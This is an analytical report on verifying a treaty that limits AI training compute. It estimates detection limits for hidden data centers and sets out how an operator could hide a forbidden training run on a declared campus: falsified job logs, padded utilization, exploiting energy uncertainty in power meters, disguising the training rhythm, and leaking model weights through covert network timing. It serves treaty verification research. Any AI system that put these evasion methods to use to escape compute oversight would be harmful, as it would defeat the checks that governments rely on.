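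The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, inspectors would need only 31 inspections for each 1 MW data center they found. But the rate is likely to rise as sites shrink, because data center chillers look like hotel chillers. Using 5% for both sizes therefore probably understates the number of inspections needed to find small sites.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year, although both sides were discussing fewer than ten. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, describes the rival figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. A visit to a warehouse is less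 sensitive than a visit to a military test site, so an AI treaty might allow many more visits. But 1,505 in one country is a lot to ask, and even the 60 needed for larger sites would take some negotiating.

### Whether the limit will move

Inspectors could make fewer visits by first checking each suspicious building remotely. If electricity records ruled out nine in ten of the false alarms at 1 MW without ruling out any real site, inspectors would need 31 visits per find instead of 301. Koopmanschap and Barten note that images and power records are independent sources, so a building that looks ordinary in one may stand out in the other. The records would rule out most offices but few of the hospitals and cold stores, which also use power around the clock.

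Satellites are improving as well. SatVu launched HotSat-2, its second thermal satellite, on March 30, 2026, and FAS expects its images to show useful detail on buildings and equipment. A larger fleet could photograph the same building at several times of day, letting analysts check for the steady temperature that Scher and Thiergart describe. At 1 MW, analysts would have to distinguish a data center from a refrigerated warehouse, and nobody has published a test of that.

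Automation could make it cheaper to search a whole country. Utah's state mapping office has already tried computer vision on one part of the problem, looking for cooling towers in aerial images because the state's health department wanted to know where they were (Neemann 2023, *Results Update*). The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a more ambitious system. An analyst would type a description of a facility, and the software would search images of the entire globe for matches, including places that no human has labeled.

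FAS called the automatic detection of data centers "primarily conceptual" in 2026, citing the need for large amounts of training data and the difficulty of telling data centers from other industrial buildings. The first obstacle looks temporary, since Gemma 3 needed only a few examples to improve at recognizing wastewater plants, and Epoch AI's database already has dozens of labeled data centers, though mostly large ones. The second is harder to overcome. Better software can combine many weak clues, such as a row of generators, a new power line and an unusually empty parking lot, for every building in a country, but it can't tell a data center from another building if the images show no difference between them.

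Images alone can probably reveal data centers only down to a certain size. Sites between 3 and 10 MW can still have more cooling and backup power than their floor area would explain, so good automated analysis might find most of them. By 1 MW the equipment is standard, and finding the sites would depend on records that only a cooperating government can supply.

A government can also hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined effort could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. They convert this to 10 to 100 MW, so hiding that much could raise the detection limit up to tenfold. They stress that the uncertainty is large because researchers outside government have barely studied the question.

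Nuclear inspectors face a similar contest. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models technology useful to a secret weapons program as improving every year, while detection improves in steps, when governments invest in new sensors. In one scenario, proliferators' technology improves faster while inspection budgets and methods stay the same. The comparison with AI is loose, because the satellites and image software that would find data centers are also commercial products that improve without a treaty budget. But these products don't provide utility records or a right to enter buildings. Lowering the detection limit to 1 MW would require both, and governments would have to agree to them in advance.

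## A small run inside a large declared campus

An operator can carry out a forbidden run on a campus it has declared by passing the run off as something else. A bigger campus has more legitimate work to hide the run among.

### The run's share of the campus

A campus with one million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds the size of Colossus 2, delivers about 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 29,000 H100s over the same period, or about 3% of the campus's compute, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 0.3%. At the largest site of August 2024, which had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, the 10²⁶ run would have taken more than a third of the chips.

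If the record for computing capacity at one site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a run of fixed size will fall to a tenth of its present share of the largest site's capacity in about two years, even if training methods don't improve. At the slower growth in current construction plans, this would take about three years. An operator can shrink the share further by spreading the run over nine months instead of 100 days, which brings the 10²⁶ run down to 1.1% of the campus.

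### What a 6% audit error would leave room for

The most relevant published target for accuracy comes from a plan to slow AI development by limiting the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company regularly publish how it divides its computing, and that an outside auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, and 7% sits idle. They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies faced strong pressure to cheat.

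On a campus of one million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips. Those could perform 2×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, enough for two runs of 10²⁶ or twenty of 10²⁵.

This comparison is only indicative, because the 6% describes how a whole company's computing divides into categories, not the chance of missing one run at one site. For a company with five such campuses, the 10²⁶ run is 0.6% of the total. The 6% is also an untested estimate. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

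Auditors could miss the run even if they knew the exact split. The plan includes a possible 15% cap on capabilities research, and 15% of the campus could perform about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A company could therefore train a forbidden model within its allowance and report the percentages truthfully. But auditors who can't determine the overall split might still notice one suspicious job. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, and an operator would need about 207,000 chips, a fifth of the campus, to finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time.

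### Logs and reruns

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors must check that the computing they can see follows the claimed split and that no computing happens outside their view. A rule requiring approval before training runs would need both checks.

Inspectors would start with a log of every job. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the entry for a research job would record its chip-hours, owner, chip type, code and data, and link to any other jobs it started. Those links would help inspectors detect compute structuring, in which a developer splits a large run into jobs that each stay under the legal limit. Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting such splitting is likely feasible under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*).

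But the operator writes the log. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips provide little trustworthy data about their own activity and that a resourceful operator can modify them. Inspectors would therefore pick log entries at random, rerun the work on a computer they trust, and compare the results. Small differences in how chips round numbers have made exact comparison difficult, and if inspectors accept approximate matches, an operator can hide extra work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that modern software for inference (answering users' requests) can produce exactly reproducible results without slowing down, if the operator records the right information.

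Suppose the operator logs the hidden run as customer service, and that every check of a false entry exposes it. If false entries make up a share *s* of the logged chip-hours, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

The table gives the number of checks, each covering one chip-hour, needed for a 95% chance of catching a 100-day run.

| Hidden run | Share of a campus of 1 million H100-equivalents | Checks needed | Share of a campus of 10 million | Checks needed |
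|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.29% | 1,000 | 0.029% | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9% | 100 | 0.29% | 1,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 29% | 9 | 2.9% | 100 |

The smaller campus logs 2.4 billion chip-hours in 100 days, so even 10,000 checks would be a tiny sample. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, also relies on random sampling, which "only needs to catch a single instance of cheating". One commenter doubted that this would work if inspectors had to judge whether each job was acceptable, instead of applying a fixed FLOP limit or a list of permitted models.

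An operator can also cheat with log entries that would all pass a rerun. It can do all the customer work it reports, finish early, and log the time as if the work had needed every chip. To notice a 10²⁶ run hidden this way, inspectors would have to tell a campus working at 40% utilization from one at 38.8%. For a 10²⁵ run, they would have to tell 40% from 39.9%. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilization for a given job as an unsolved research problem. Idle chips pose a similar difficulty, since the 7% in Dean and Larsen's example would be 70,000 chips, more than twice as many as the 10²⁶ run needs.

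### Watching what leaves the site

An operator who has trained a forbidden model will probably want to use it elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that would sit on every data line into a campus and compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors could later choose a fingerprint, require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, and test whether the declared jobs would have produced it.

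The design targets sites with 100,000 chips or more. It tries to stop the results of a hidden run from getting out, but doesn't interfere with the run itself. A model with 500 billion internal numbers fills about 500 gigabytes at 8 bits each, whatever the size of the campus. The operator could leak that file over 100 days by sending about 58 kilobytes a second, or five millionths of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit line. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want the equipment to change the timing of data packets and rewrite the parts that could carry a secret message. They assume that guards prevent anyone from bypassing the equipment, for instance by carrying a hard drive out. The operator could also keep the model on the campus and send out only its answers, which are much smaller.

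### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter that the operator can't tamper with might seem to limit the total work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much an operator could still hide. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100 chip they measured a range of about 25 to 1, mostly because of the number format. Their limit has this form:

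hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

An operator can run the declared work on data that happen to need little energy, then use the energy saved for hidden work. The total still looks like that of a run on more demanding data with nothing hidden. The limit on hidden work falls as inspectors learn more or can assume more. Each row of the table adds to the knowledge or assumptions in the row above.

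| What inspectors know or assume | Most that could be hidden, as a share of the chip's peak capacity |
|---|---|
| Meter reading and the declared work's number format | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 34% |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads tested | 7.1% |
| The chip is in use throughout, so its overhead can't be that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

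The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work in an 8-bit format can run twice as fast as declared work in a 16-bit one. These figures are worst cases, but in a real test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that a run with no hidden work could have used.

A 10²⁶ run takes 3% of the million-chip campus for 100 days at 40% utilization, or about 1.2% of the campus's *peak* capacity over that time. If the 5.9% limit applied to the whole campus, the operator could hide 5×10²⁶ operations, enough for five such runs. Whether it would apply is unknown, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and don't offer a limit for a whole facility. The limits below the first row also depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can establish yet. Without it, rerunning the work leaves the limit near 100%.

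### Recognizing training by its rhythm

Meters can also help inspectors identify what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built software to track this rhythm in readings from a single meter for the whole facility. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training runs, the software detected at least 96% of them within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

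In those tests, training made up about 90% of the AI load. The software also detected every run in tests with smaller shares, down to 20%. A 3% share is well below that range. If the campus is allowed to do some training, the meter also detects permitted runs, and it can't show whose run it has detected or how large the run is.

The best disguise found was to vary the amount of work between exchanges. It let 13% of runs escape detection for a full day, but in a small-scale test the operator needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. With that increase, a 10²⁶ run would take 5.6% of the campus's computing instead of 2.9%.

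Meters closer to the chips would make the campus's size less important. A hall with 100,000 chips is a tenth of the campus, so a 10²⁶ run confined to one hall would be 29% of the hall's load, which is back within the tested range. The operator could then spread the run across all ten halls, but chips in different halls would have to exchange data, so inspectors would have a reason to monitor the internal network as well.

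When inspectors measure a single chip, the signal doesn't depend on the run's share of the campus. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded it while it was idle or doing permitted inference. Software trained only on those recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models, but they used the chips' own sensors, which an operator might tamper with.

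Using probes on a whole campus would be harder. Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single event gives only a rough estimate, but at that rate a million chips would set off more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore brief, isolated alarms, since a hidden run would keep thousands of chips in alarm for weeks. They could also fit probes to a random sample of chips, but they would have to move the probes without warning, because an operator who knew which chips had them would use other chips for the hidden run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post, warns that deterrence weakens if an operator can blame anomalies on malfunctions, and that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation.

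The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. When Kimpson added training to 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Where the rules permit some training, inspectors would have to include it in the recordings, and forbidden training might then look normal. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes a rule that allows only inference from one that allows training up to a FLOP limit. The second is arguably harder to verify because inspectors have to measure the run, whereas any training violates an inference-only rule.

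### How ready the tools are

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed the amount and allocation of computing among the things inspectors could verify then or in the near future. Measurements from 2026 make that look optimistic when an operator is trying to cheat. The most advanced verification tool is the exact rerun of inference. The chip-level probe works on one chip with a small model, the facility meter works in simulation, and the network recorder is a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

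Interest in such methods is growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on them in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down. That would at least make a small run easier to find, because the 29 MW needed for a 10²⁶ run would be obvious at a campus that should be drawing almost nothing.

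### The accuracy that growth demands

As frontier campuses grow, small runs become harder to detect for inspectors who check only a campus's totals. On a campus of one million H100-equivalents, their error would have to stay below 3% to rule out a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and below 0.3% to rule out one of 10²⁵. On a campus of ten million, the limits are 0.3% and 0.03%. Nothing published in 2026 suggests that totals alone could give that accuracy, even at today's largest sites.

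Checks on individual jobs or chips scale much better. A site ten times larger needs only about ten times as many random checks, and a probe on a chip works equally well at any site. These methods could remain effective as campuses grow if inspectors get enough access and the operator can't predict where they will look.

Negotiators could also set the permitted error as a number of chips. A limit of 20,000 unexplained H100-equivalents would rule out a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a campus of any size. A 2% limit would allow the same 20,000 at a campus of one million H100-equivalents, but 100,000 if the campus grew to five million.

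## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The hidden runs in the calculations so far had a fixed size of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. But better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller runs. Researchers' estimates of the yearly fall range from about 3× to 60×. Required compute would fall tenfold in 25 months at the slowest of these rates and in 7 months at the fastest.

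### How researchers estimate the rate

Estimating the rate of decline requires knowing the capability, training compute and release date of many models. Capability is hard to compare over several years because tests stop distinguishing models as the models improve. Epoch AI explains that a test can only separate models in the middle of its range, since weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%.

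Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 38 tests on one scale, much as chess ratings rank players who have never played each other. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the test's difficulty. They then chose a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each test to best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models.

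The next step relates capability to compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

The number *k* measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average *k* was 0.168. Given *k*, one can calculate any model's *b* from its capability and compute.

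Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could use that improvement to get a better model from the same compute. Alternatively, it could settle for the same capability and divide the compute by:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Small changes in *k* change the estimate a lot because *k* is part of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fall of 4× a year, the original LLaMA family 5×, and LLaMA 3.1 20×. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

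### Estimates from 3× to 60×

The older standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5× using a different measure of capability, a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that the model can complete 50% of the time. The paper compares time horizon with training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

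The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The estimate does not use *k*. The team picked a score on a widely used index of AI tests, found the model that had reached it with the least compute by each of a series of dates, and drew a line through the results. They then did the same for other scores. The median fall was 16× a year. An average with subjective weights was 57×, rounded up to 60× in the title.

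One critic objected that this result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers reportedly made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute, which would make later models look like enormous improvements. When MIRI removed both models, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The wide spread of results is still a problem, since those for individual scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The median is less sensitive to such extremes, so the median of 16× deserves more weight than the original average of 60×.

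| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 25 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon of AI agents | 3.5× | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 38 tests, data to late 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Same data | 9× (3–40×) | 13 months |
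| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Same data | 57× | 7 months |

### Progress at the frontier and catching up

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The frontier rate is how much improved methods help a leading developer who is trying to build the strongest model yet. Measuring it requires knowing how last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute, which usually nobody has tested. The catch-up rate is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Analysts can observe this rate directly from release dates, scores and compute.

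Catching up is often easier than going first. Followers know that the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of stronger models. The first developer may also have used far more compute than necessary.

The main risk to a treaty with a fixed capability threshold is the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A covert project only has to reach a level that other developers may have passed years earlier, and it can wait until doing so takes much less compute.

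The measured catch-up rates may still be too high for this purpose. Developers tune their models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a small new model can match an old model's score without matching its abilities. The rate also depends on how efficiently the older model used compute. MIRI's critic suggested separate rates for catching up with wasteful models such as Grok 3 and with efficient ones such as Claude. If negotiators base the capability threshold on an efficient model, later developers will have less waste to remove, so the compute needed to reach it may fall more slowly.

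The two sides' forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. In late 2025, MIRI expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall by about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance that the fall would be between 2× and 200×. The critic predicted that by September 2026 a developer would use about 3×10²³ FLOP to match the score of a DeepSeek model that had taken 3.8×10²⁴. That is a fall of 13×, although the critic thought the score would exaggerate the real progress.

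### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Such first-hand evidence is rare because leading developers normally keep these figures secret. The fullest account is *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. It reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even without limiting the speed of its own research. California and New York use the same figure to decide which models their AI safety laws cover.

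Anthropic didn't say which models fell below the line. Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 probably did and the larger Mythos and Fable models probably didn't. The statement also doesn't cover unreleased models. By November, the strongest of these scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best released model.

The figure also covers only single training runs. Running experiments and producing synthetic training data take a great deal of additional compute, which is one reason Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Mythos 5's training compute helped produce Opus 4.8 but presumably isn't counted in Opus 4.8's total.

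An upper limit on compute gives only a rough minimum for the rate of progress. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At most 17 months later, Anthropic had advanced the frontier with models that used less than a fifth of that, so the compute needed fell by at least 3× a year. The true rate could be much higher, because many of the Claude runs used well below 10²⁶ FLOP and the models were better than Grok 4. But Grok 4 may have been another wasteful starting point, which would inflate the estimate.

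Outsiders had assumed larger runs. Two days before the disclosure, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov had guessed 3×10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models and now thinks it may have been about a quarter of that. Nesov's hardware estimate only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because the new guess assumes slower 16-bit arithmetic. Inspectors who look for chips and megawatts should therefore lower their expectations by only a factor of two.

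If outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train recent models more than that used for older ones, their published rates of efficiency progress are too low. But Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家, so the correction may not apply to every developer. To match that efficiency, a covert project would need to learn Anthropic's methods from publications, former employees or theft.

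### Better data and better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested where the gains come from. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

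If those factors multiply, the total is 44× over six years, or only about 1.9× a year. The experiment leaves out reinforcement learning and the secret methods of leading developers, and its runs were a millionth the size of a 10²⁵ run. So 1.9× suggests what someone using only public pretraining methods at small scale could gain each year, but it isn't a good estimate for the frontier.

Better data accounts for a large share of the fall in required compute, which makes a treaty harder to enforce. A covert project can copy a good public dataset without understanding why it works or repeating the experiments that produced it. Private data would be harder to obtain, and leading developers increasingly produce their own.

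### Gains that appear only in large runs

Some methods help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each piece of text. In the paper's hypothetical numbers, this design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A covert project that shrank its run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁰ FLOP would lose most of that benefit.

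The usual way of measuring progress can miss this loss. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3×10²⁵ FLOP the next. The older methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so progress appears to be 3.3×. But if the company used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the older methods would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5×. The smaller figure better fits a covert project that can't enlarge its run.

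The gap is small over one year but compounds. With these invented figures, required compute would fall tenfold in about 30 months instead of 23. Ho and colleagues warn that progress may be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, and they lacked the data to check. Their rate is therefore more reliable for the first tenfold reduction below today's frontier runs than for the third or fourth.

### Copying from a stronger model

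In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model gets much of the larger one's ability without the compute that first produced it. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data to measure the effect of training compute alone, but a covert project would have no reason to avoid distillation.

Distillation helps most if the project can use or steal a model that is already above the capability threshold. If a treaty stopped everyone before they reached the threshold, a violator would have no such model to distill and would have to get there first, which tends to take more compute. So required compute would probably fall more slowly if governments acted before dangerous models existed than if they acted afterward.

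### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan notes that it can't measure anything a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Figures reported by 机器之心 show how much reinforcement learning can add.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
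| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the losses of Claude and OpenAI models aren't comparable, because the companies measure them on different data. Within OpenAI's models, though, o3 is far more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse pretraining loss. A covert project could likewise use reinforcement learning to improve an openly available pretrained model, which would save it all the compute needed for pretraining.

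These techniques seem to have sped up progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The index reflects growth in compute as well as better methods, so the fall in required compute may not have accelerated by the same amount, but a rate estimated from 2012 to 2023 is probably too low for the years since.

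Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that allowing AI agents more compute per task changes their measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to move. So some of the compute that seems to have been saved in training is now used when the model runs. How much this helps inspectors depends on the danger. A model that guides a novice through making a biological weapon needs to serve only one person, while a project that runs thousands of AI agents at once needs a large cluster, which inspectors might find even if they missed the training run.

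### Research that needs compute

Progress in algorithms comes from experiments, and experiments use chips. If compute limits the pace of research, a treaty that restricts chips will also slow the fall in required compute. Whitfill and colleagues built a model on this assumption, in which the long-run relationship is:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments add to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. All growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute turns a yearly fall of 3.5× into one of √3.5×, or about 1.9×. If a treaty froze experimental compute, methods would still improve, but more slowly each year.

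Slower growth in compute spending could delay AI progress substantially even without a treaty. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which the company's spending on compute grows more slowly after about 2028. In their model, that slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033.

Their evidence supports only part of the model. Across 30 data points, time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both AI model families they tested, as the model predicts. But they assumed that experiments limit research more than the supply of researchers does, and they call that assumption contestable. Compute, staff and algorithms have all grown together, so it is hard to tell from past trends which mattered most.

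How fast the required compute falls also depends on the compute used for research worldwide, not just by the covert project. A project with a few thousand chips could use every method that developers elsewhere publish. Chip limits would slow the fall only if they covered most of the places where such research happens.

### AI systems that do the research

Whitfill and colleagues also extend their model so that progress depends on both compute and researchers. In this version, AI systems could sustain progress by supplying more research labor while the number of chips stays fixed. A treaty would still limit how many of these AI researchers could work at once, because they also run on chips, but each new generation could do more with the same hardware.

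Estimates of the present effect differ. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one part of research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees a speed-up of about 2× from additional research labor, with no sign yet that a compute shortage is holding it back. Davidson thinks that this rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but that the limit could still appear later.

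Davidson was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can't check the central finding, and METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

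Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from public OpenAI data that the company's loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Better training methods lower loss, but so does using more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and trained on much more hardware. If so, ordinary human research and the extra hardware could explain most of the jump.

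Anthropic's recent acceleration may have an ordinary explanation too. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, but at different times. If so, their figures don't yet show that AI-run research is making required compute fall faster, though they don't rule this out for the coming years.

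### A rate for a treaty

Without a treaty, 6× a year is a sensible central estimate for the fall in required compute, with 3× and 16× as plausible alternatives. The lowest published rate leaves out reinforcement learning and is close to the minimum from the Grok 4 comparison. The 57× average depends too heavily on a few extreme results. A rate above 6× is more plausible than one below 3×, because a covert project can copy from stronger models and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders have overestimated the compute used in recent runs.

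A treaty that limited computing power worldwide could lower the rate to perhaps 2× or 3×, especially if it also restricted research. This range rests mostly on Whitfill and colleagues' model, since nobody has observed AI research under such limits. AI systems that could do good research with few experiments would raise the rate again.

None of these rates is safe to extend for a decade. MIRI's data cover each capability level for less than two and a half years. At 6× a year, a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 1.7×10¹⁸ in ten years, or about 70 minutes on a single H100. The decline will very likely slow before then, but the existing estimates don't show when.

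## When a run of fixed capability becomes too small to detect

The argument's third premise depends on when a threshold-level run will fit in a site below the detection limit of about 10 MW. We can calculate that date from the compute the run needs today and the rates at which methods and chips improve.

### Computing per watt and per dollar

A hidden site has to keep its power use low, so the relevant measure of chip progress is operations per watt. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives two inconsistent figures for how fast leading chips improve on this measure, roughly 40% a year and a doubling about every 2.7 years (29% a year). The higher figure matches Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which reports a doubling every two years.

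Other comparisons support the lower estimate. Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computing per watt as its A100 (2020), a gain of 32% a year. An older Epoch AI study found that the efficiency of machine-learning chips doubled every three years, which is a gain of 26% a year. A gain of 30% a year is therefore a reasonable central estimate, and 40% is the high end.

Future gains may be smaller. Some of the past improvement came from using fewer bits for each number. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

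Performance per dollar has improved faster. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. A hidden site would also improve in jumps, whenever its operator replaced the chips.

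Price is a small obstacle for a government. At the construction cost of $38 billion per gigawatt given earlier, a 10 MW site costs about $380 million. Epoch AI finds that the watts consumed per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, so a 10 MW site built in a later year should cost about the same but have more computing capacity.

Price matters more for companies and poorer states. Completing 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days takes 290,000 H100s, which would cost $7.5 billion at the 2025 price of $26,000 each. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year and each dollar buys 49% more compute each year, the cost falls about ninefold a year, to under $100 million after two years. An agreement that restricted chip sales would probably push prices up again.

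### Running a model and training one

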